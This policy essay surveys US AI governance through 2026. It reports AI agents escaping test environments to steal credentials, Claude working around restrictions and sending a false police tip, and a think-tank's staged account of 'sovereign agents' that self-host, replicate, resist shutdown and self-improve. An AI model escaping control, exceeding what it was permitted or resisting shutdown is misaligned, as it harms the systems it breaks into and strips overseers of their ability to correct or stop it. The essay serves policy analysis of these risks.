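An export license restricts who may use a model, so it would not have addressed the next problem, which arose while companies were testing their own agents. The best-known case involved OpenAI and the open-model website Hugging Face. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got onto the public internet and stole passwords and access keys. Agents in such an evaluation are instructed to hack, so one that gets out is already trying to break into systems.

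The essay *on the loose*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains why the incident was less dangerous than it sounds. The agents were acting on outside systems, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort someone could have unplugged the machines. The agents did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, as an agent trying to survive would have done. Ball, who helped draft the 2025 AI Action Plan, called them rogue but "not truly sovereign", and warned that this would change.

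In *Out of Bounds*, an August CSIS commentary, Mehta (2026) blamed both the AI companies' cybersecurity and the regulatory structures that oversee AI. The criticism of regulation is easy to support. With Biden's order gone, the federal government required neither reports nor tests. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and a company whose agent does so during a test may not have intended it.

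State law also has a gap. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers report critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a frontier model. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so stolen passwords would not qualify under that heading.

Companies disclosed their agents' escapes in 2026 without the safe harbor that Alstott had proposed, which is to their credit. But officials who depend on such disclosures learn only what companies have noticed and chosen to publish.

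Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, argued for independent oversight after the breakouts. They described advanced AI as having crossed a threshold from commercial software to a strategic national asset. They treated that status as a reason for oversight, much as a government that depends on a nuclear plant has more reason to inspect it. By contrast, people who call AI a strategic national asset are usually arguing for building it faster.

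AI companies responded by closing off their tests. After finding in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for IST, Verma (2026) argues that this leaves the harder problem unsolved, because the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what agents can do. One of Anthropic's own cases supports her argument. In July a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

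### CNAS on agents that nobody can switch off

In late October, CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. Egan and Withers had given loss of control much less space a year earlier in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*.

*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a post by an AI agent on a blog it runs, summarizes the report's central distinction between persistent and sovereign agents. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that it could complete, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. The agents that escaped in 2026 had limited tasks, so none was sovereign. In the press, Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) contrasted agents that go rogue on a task with agents that never stop.

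According to Hermes, CNAS names seven capabilities and divides them into two stages:

1. Minimal sovereignty takes two capabilities. The agent can keep itself hosted, meaning that it secures its own model and the computers it runs on, and it can change its own instructions over time.
2. Expanded sovereignty adds five more: acquiring resources, increasing the number of copies in different places, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

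Hosting is the hardest of these to imagine an agent managing without human help, because computers cost money. If a server able to run a large model rents for $20 an hour, keeping one copy running costs about $175,000 a year. An agent would have to earn that, steal it or find someone willing to pay. A smaller model could run on a cheap machine, but it would probably be worse at all seven capabilities. An agent built on a model with published weights would not need to steal its own weights before moving, which is one advantage over OpenAI's escaped agents.

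Loss of control becomes irreversible when shutting down any single machine no longer stops the AI. The operators of one agent can unplug it, as OpenAI could have done. But if copies are running on rented and hijacked computers in many countries, and can replace those that investigators find, no one may ever be sure that all of them are gone. CNAS calls this "proliferation with no kill switch", describing a problem from alignment research in the language of arms control.

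CNAS judged that such agents, if not already possible, soon would be. According to Hermes, the 2026 incidents CNAS cited were escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, unauthorized attacks reported by Britain's AI Security Institute, and reported escapes at the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Together they are good evidence that agents can get out of test environments and attack real systems, but they are not evidence that an agent can support itself for months or that agents adopt survival as an open-ended goal.

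The recommendations Hermes lists are more ordinary than the threat:

- AI companies should name sovereign agents in their safety frameworks and test for them.
- Lawmakers should require transparency and the reporting of incidents.
- Developers and government agencies should together build kill switches, and places to test agents that have no connection to outside networks.
- Congress should "hold those who release sovereign agents liable for the harms that follow".
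- Government and industry should form a joint body modeled on the Conficker Working Group.

Conficker was a computer worm that infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008. Its makers sent it instructions through internet addresses that it generated automatically, and Microsoft, internet registries and security researchers formed the working group to block those addresses. The group cut the worm off from its makers but did not clean most of the infected computers, and Conficker kept circulating for years. It is a mixed precedent because it shows that competitors and governments can cooperate quickly against malicious software, but the method worked only because Conficker relied on outside instructions, and a sovereign agent by definition acts without them.

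The liability proposal also shows how CNAS made loss of control manageable for security officials. People may release such an agent on purpose, as hackers release a worm. The danger then starts with a culprit, even if nobody, including the culprit, can stop the agent later.

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026), published the same week, proposed three changes that would hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent disasters, because a company that causes one cannot pay for it. Courts could partly correct for this by awarding extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been large ones, as Weil has argued since 2024. Extra damages might matter in cases like the Hugging Face theft.

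### Who was listening

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the open letter calling for a pause, worked with IST on a survey of national security practitioners' views of AI. IST calls the survey the first of its kind. IST then gathered people from industry, government and research to discuss the results (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security*).

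The survey is better evidence of FLI's strategy than of what security officials believe. FLI has campaigned for limits on advanced AI, and practitioners who already worry about AI are more likely to answer questions about it. But FLI's choice of partner and audience suggests a change in strategy. It addressed its 2023 letter to AI companies, and three years later it was surveying people in national security.

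General-purpose think tanks also took up the subject. In September 2026 scholars from across the Brookings Institution contributed to a collection titled *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* In 2022 Brookings was publishing objections to gaps in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and a collection on whether AI might end humanity would have seemed out of place beside them.

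### What the 2026 bills take from these proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. A separate AI Kill Switch Act would require shutdown mechanisms for agents.

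| Measure | Bill | Who had asked for something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block a dangerous model | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Alstott in 2023, Romney and three other senators in 2024 |
| Government approval before release | MONITOR | Alstott in 2023, the same senators in 2024 |
| Government evaluators inside AI companies | SAFE AI | Alstott in 2023, though he wanted independent assessors |
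| Developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm others | SAFE AI | Weil and CNAS in October 2026 |
| Government limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI | FLI's pause letter in 2023, which asked companies to stop voluntarily |
| Mandatory kill switches for agents | AI Kill Switch Act | CNAS recommended building them, but after the bill |

The oldest of these ideas have lasted best. All three proposals include the power that Alstott asked for and Biden left out. The resemblance on liability is weak evidence of CNAS's influence, since holding people responsible for the harm they cause is among the oldest ideas in law.

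The most surprising entry is the SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of capabilities, which would let the government impose a slowdown. Senators of both parties had dismissed a six-month pause in 2023. The new draft is still far from a consensus, since it has one Republican backer and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) opposes the Act on security grounds, arguing that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in 1993, with the government holding a copy of each key. Critics objected that anyone who stole the keys would have the same access as the police. The comparison is partly fair. An attacker who stole a kill switch could shut agents down, which is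 dangerous if they are running a power grid, but the theft need not expose anyone's secrets, whereas a stolen Clipper key would have. A kill switch would also do little against a sovereign agent that had already learned to change its own software, so the measure is better suited to dealing with careless companies than with the threat CNAS describes.

The 2026 proposals differ from the language of 2023 in what officials are meant to look for. Biden's order focused on capability, and classed a model as dangerous if it could evade human control through deception. The senators' 2024 licensing framework covered only misuse. The SAFE AI Act's liability provision concerns conduct, and would cover a false police tip as well as a catastrophe.

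Lawmakers still don't agree on what loss of control means in practice. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, noted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that the term had already reached California's law, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. IST treats it as a slow slide through five levels, CNAS treats it as agents securing their own survival, and California's law recognizes it only once someone has been hurt. A court deciding liability can do without a definition because the harm has already happened, but a regulator with the power to block a model has to decide beforehand and so needs one.

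## Which alignment concerns gained policy attention and which lost it

By late 2026, a California law and several bills in Congress addressed loss of control. The table shows whether federal officials mentioned each concern, paid for research on it, tested models for it or made companies act on it. It includes bias and harm to users, which are not always alignment problems, because the people who raise them compete for the same officials' attention.

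| Concern | Binding federal rule | Federal testing of models | When its position changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Companies reported test results, 2023 to January 2025; DNA screening as a condition of research grants, ordered in 2023 and proposed again in 2025 | Since 2024 | Hardly changed with the new president |
| Cyber misuse | Companies reported test results, 2023 to January 2025; an 18-day license order in June 2026 | Since 2024; classified tests ordered in June 2026 | Rose in 2026 |
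| Theft of models | Companies reported their protections, 2023 to January 2025 | None | Fell in January 2025, recovered a little that December |
| Deception and evasion of oversight | Part of the definition of a dangerous model, 2023 to January 2025 | CAISI must look for it only in adversaries' models | Fell in June 2025 |
| Loss of control | Companies reported tests for self-replication, 2023 to January 2025 | "System autonomy", October 2024 to June 2025 | Fell in 2025, returned in the 2026 bills |
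| Concentration of power | None | None | Mentioned in 2023, little since |
| Bias and discrimination | Rules for agencies' own AI, from 2024 | None published for frontier models | Fell in January 2025 |
| Harm to users | Removal of fake sexual images, from 2025 | None | Rose from 2024, mostly in states and courts |

Cyber misuse has gained more policy attention than the other concerns. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the June 2026 executive order set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and lets officials choose "trusted partners" who get early access to new models. Think tanks have concentrated on cyber misuse too. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a plan named after Anthropic's Mythos model, recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collect information on AI risks and share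 it with CAISI and the agencies that defend networks, so that they can fix software flaws before attackers find them.

Model theft fits a security agency's idea of a threat better than any other concern in the table, yet no federal rule sets a minimum standard of protection against it for AI companies in general. Biden only required companies to report their protections, and Trump ended that requirement. In the defense law of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, but these cover only contractors.

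Deception by AI models lost policy attention when officials rewrote the testing mandate in 2025. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which presents a method for scoring policy documents, helps explain why. Its national security score covers threats from "adversaries leveraging AI", export controls and cyber defense, while testing, incident reporting and human oversight count toward a separate safety score. Addressing the risk that an American model deceives its American developer would therefore add nothing to a policy's security score, and that risk has been just as hard to fit into a security agency's mandate.

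In March 2026, CNAS (2026) described misalignment as a military problem. If a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at finding the wrong targets. It can also pass its tests, because the flaw may not show during development.

Concentration of power got little policy attention. Biden's 2023 order told agencies to address "concentrated control of key inputs" to AI, and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission studied the large cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither led to a rule. Some critics think security policy makes the problem worse. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley, treats national security claims as "contested political arguments" and asks which communities gain from controls on compute and which face AI-enabled surveillance and violence. Its funders include the Pentagon and the Founders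 Pledge Fund.

Funding has only loosely matched policy attention. CAISI had to run all its 2025 tests on a small budget, which the Federation of American Scientists wanted to multiply. Only Congress could fund the alignment research in that year's Action Plan.

### Two attempts to measure the framing

Two studies have tried to measure how official language treats AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 "speech acts", meaning documents or statements by people with the authority to shape debate, from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labeled passages with 30 codes such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", some from securitization theory and others added after a first reading, and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

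"Security" ranked first with 1,367 passages and "risk" second with 1,135, while "adversary" had 255. Long documents dominate these totals, so shares within a single document are more useful. In an NSCAI report, militarization made up 10.67 percent of the coded passages and regulation 3.34 percent. In Biden's 2023 executive order, militarization made up 1.60 percent and regulation 20.32 percent.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutions. Defense bodies exist to face adversaries, so they describe AI in those terms, and rivalry with China reinforces this. Civilian departments already have regulations they can extend, so they treat unusual dangers as routine administrative matters. Scientists mostly describe a threat to all of humanity, which securitization theory calls macrosecuritization. The two researchers also considered whether Republican administrations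 are more inclined to describe AI as a threat, but they had too few texts to tell.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe consequences that depend on which danger a government fears. A state that makes its companies limit what models can do with pathogens protects other countries too, and securing model weights against China also keeps them from terrorists. But a state that mainly wants to beat a rival will probably militarize AI, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. They prefer ordinary regulation, and point out that reporting rules like Biden's are normal for drugs and aircraft and need no emergency to justify them. Both work for an organization that studies global catastrophic risks, so they share the concern but object to some of the language.

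The study cannot show what effect the four defense think tanks had, because its reference list includes none of their publications. It does suggest that the think tanks' involvement did not always lead to threatening language, since RAND helped draft the 2023 order, which was much calmer in tone than the NSCAI report.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used software instead of hand coding. They compared official documents from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. Their program moved a window of 15 words through the texts, recorded which terms appeared together and drew a network of the links. To find out whether two terms x and y appear together more often than chance would produce, they used this score:

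NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

The score measures how often two terms appear in the same window of text, relative to chance. A score of 0 means they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. In the European texts "safety" was closest to "health" (0.517), and in the Chinese texts the word for safety and security was closest to "stability" (0.242). In the American texts "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things: certifying products in Europe, maintaining social order in China and trying to make systems work well in the United States.

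The American documents that Guo and Zhang analyzed did not read like security documents. The best-connected terms were "risk", "right", "AI" and "privacy", while "bias" ranked level with "safety", and "discrimination" level with "security". This is only weak evidence that ethics language survived the turn toward security, because Guo and Zhang combined texts from two administrations, so their figures cannot show whether the language changed from one to the next. The 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* may also have heavily influenced the results, since the most frequent American term was "automated system", the *Blueprint*'s term for what it covered.

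The American sample is also very small, since the published scores imply only about 2,000 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 of them, which is the number a single use of a word produces when a 15-word window moves one word at a time. The finding about what Americans mean by safety may therefore depend on only one or two sentences. Since Guo and Zhang used only official texts, they cannot tell whether a think tank, a company or a civil servant supplied the words.

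*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* applied the same theory of securitization to a wider sample of 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025 and found different risks, namely biased algorithms, lost jobs and disinformation. Leach's study of Senate hearings found that industry witnesses supplied many of the beliefs that senators adopted. None of these studies traces a phrase from a think tank's report into a government document, which would be needed to support a claim about influence.

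### Does security language lower the standard of safety?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race has let AI companies and AI safety groups weaken the standards that engineers apply to dangerous machines. Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk, separated the experts' job of estimating how likely a harm is from society's job of deciding how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought that a democracy also weighs how harm falls on individuals, so that one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people each disabled for a day,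 although the total is the same. He associated counting only the total with autocracies and armies.

Engineers can then test a system against the limit. One common scheme has four levels, and a safety system at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system meets its limit in a particular setting.

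Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have kept terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changed what they mean. A safety case is meant to show that a system meets its targets, but Google DeepMind's framework used one to set them. Anthropic proposed arguing that its models would not "strategically undermine our safety measures", without giving a probability that anyone could check. "Red-teaming" used to mean a staged attack on an organization's defenses and now often means typing harmful requests into a chatbot. No one certifies a vehicle for every possible use, yet companies offer general test scores as evidence that a model is ready for military work.

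Khlaaf and Myers West say the race with China makes lower safety standards acceptable to officials. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI for defense, ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" instead of a framework built on existing military standards. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Khlaaf and Myers West fear that armed forces will buy systems with only a "veneer of safety", that errors will add up when one model's output feeds another in choosing targets, and that civilian regulators will copy the lower standards. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the military to keep its own testing rules.

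CAISI, the government's AI testing body, mostly tests what a person could do with a model. Its tests would not show a commander how often the model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. No American rule on frontier AI has set a maximum acceptable risk, and Biden's executive order let a company release a model regardless of its test results.

The claim that security language lowered the standard is harder to support outside the military, because general AI models had no numerical standard to lower and the *Blueprint* did not propose one. The old testing methods are also difficult to apply to these models. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tries, testers need about 30,000 tries without a failure. Those tries have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a chatbot because people use it in many different ways.

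Khlaaf and Myers West also call fears about autonomous models speculative. The escapes of 2026 weaken that view but support the older engineering methods they favor, because an engineer trained in those methods would have asked about the barrier between the test and the internet before the test began.

They mostly blame companies and AI safety groups. Think tanks appear only in their citations, which include a *Politico* essay co-written by Bill Drexel of CNAS as an example of arms-race reasoning. RAND's security levels for model weights come closer to what they want, because each level specifies the attacker a company must be able to stop, but the levels don't include a failure rate.

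### Does it make regulation look like surrender?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and make rules later. Its best example is the House's vote in May 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters warned that state rules would help China win. Companies have used the same reasoning. OpenAI told the White House that state rules could "undermine" national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them.

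Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, says the belief needs three assumptions, and he attacks each one.

- **A lead will last.** He cites a ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.
- **Rules slow companies down.** After a 1992 law set up fees and deadlines for drug reviews, the typical review time at the Food and Drug Administration fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9.
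- **Arriving first makes a country safer.** He answers that deregulation makes it easier to spread disinformation now, to build biological weapons within a few years, and later to release a powerful system that nobody can recall.

The evidence for the first point is good, but only for models. A country with slightly better models can also have a much greater ability to run them. Abiri also reports that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, a figure he takes from a commentary by RAND's Lennart Heim, who argued that "America's real advantage" was not the quality of its models.

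His case on the second point is weaker. He offers a survey of investors as early evidence about AI regulation, but it covered digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He concedes that the Dodd-Frank banking law cost banks over $50 billion a year and hurt small ones most. In his drug example, reviews became faster once the regulator had money for staff, a condition that American AI policy has not met.

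Abiri uses think tank work on both sides of the argument. He takes a statement of the advantages of moving first from a 2018 CNAS report, and much of his evidence on biological weapons from CNAS and RAND. The CNAS report on biology described AI's effect so far as marginal, but he makes its warnings sound more settled than they were.

His argument applies much more strongly to the competition framing than to the security framing. People who fear losing a race have a reason to oppose rules, but those who fear a stolen model or an engineered virus often want more of them. Officials have used security to justify both the compulsory reports of 2023 and the shutdown of Anthropic's models in 2026. Alstott, the four senators who proposed licenses in 2024 and CNAS (2025) all made a security case for regulation. Even the appeal to China has limits, as the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove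 the ban on state laws.

### Did security interest help alignment research?

The best reply to both critics is that national security interest in AI gave alignment researchers things the government had never given them. Before 2023 no American agency could examine a leading model before its release, but by 2026 CAISI had agreements with five major developers. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that "securitisation" is more than a term of abuse when a technology carries real security risks, and that taking those risks seriously is good.

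Whether the access helped alignment depends on who got it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators who check a model's safety, and for cybersecurity researchers who use models to find flaws. Trump's June 2026 order deals with government access, but most alignment researchers outside the companies would need the kind given to independent evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that agencies handle both the assessments and the choice of trusted partners internally, and it recommended independent assessment and published criteria.

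*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which Jason Matheny co-wrote, said that "AI safety" had come to mean testing private companies' models. It proposed an intelligence and defense agenda for the government that "goes far beyond that". Such an agenda can bring in money and expertise, but much of the work will be secret, and alignment researchers depend on publishing their results so that others can check them.

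Abiri doubts that a lack of access to models is what holds back alignment research. He argues that researchers inside the companies already have full use of the newest models and still cannot prevent deception, because they do not understand how it arises. He thinks regulation could leave room for research, as it did for biologists who accepted limits on genetic engineering after the 1975 Asilomar conference and continued their work. This is a fair answer to people who oppose all rules, but a less convincing reason to keep outsiders away from the models, since a better theory would need to be tested on them.

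Funding offers clearer evidence, and the best example is British. After Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, it launched an alignment research fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* had argued that Washington could copy the British name as long as its institute covered both misuse and the technical risks of AI systems. The United States renamed its institute but kept only the work on misuse. The British case shows that a government can adopt security language and still fund alignment research, though it cannot show that the research would have gone unfunded without that language.

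Leicht argues that good security policy should spread power between intelligence and civilian agencies, the president and Congress, and government and outsiders. By that standard, the June 2026 order moved in the wrong direction, because it assigned the design of its tests to a small group of security officials. The IAPS plan does a little better because it keeps CAISI, a civilian body, responsible for dealing with industry and outside evaluators.

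### Where the ethics concerns went

Official attention to AI bias rose in 2023, while the think tanks' influence was growing, which suggests they did not push it off the agenda. Biden's executive order had a section on civil rights, and in March 2024 the White House budget office required agencies to check their own AI for discrimination before using it in decisions about people's rights. Ethics did get less attention than security in the compulsory reports and published tests for frontier models, and the think tanks probably contributed to that, since they had argued for oversight on security grounds.

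Policy attention to algorithmic discrimination fell sharply when the administration changed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and in April 2025 he told agencies to stop relying on "disparate impact" wherever they could. This legal principle holds that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. The principle matters a great deal for algorithms because they have no intent to prove. That same month, the budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies' use of AI but kept requirements for testing, human oversight and appeals when AI has a large effect on people.

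Some AI ethics policy moved to the states and courts, but much of it was already there. New York City passed a law on bias audits for hiring software in 2021. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, while Biden was president, and later postponed its start. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 bring a collective claim that Workday's screening software had discriminated against them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's by name.

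In the same order, he asked for a federal law that would override state rules but exempt those that protect children. Concern about harm to users has kept support in both parties. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes. California now requires companies that offer chatbot companions to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a judge let most of the case proceed.

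Abiri counts chatbots that hold people's attention with harmful content as a form of misalignment already visible today. If he is right, a parent's lawsuit brought one of the first alignment failures before an American court. The defense think tanks had largely left the subject of such chatbots to others.
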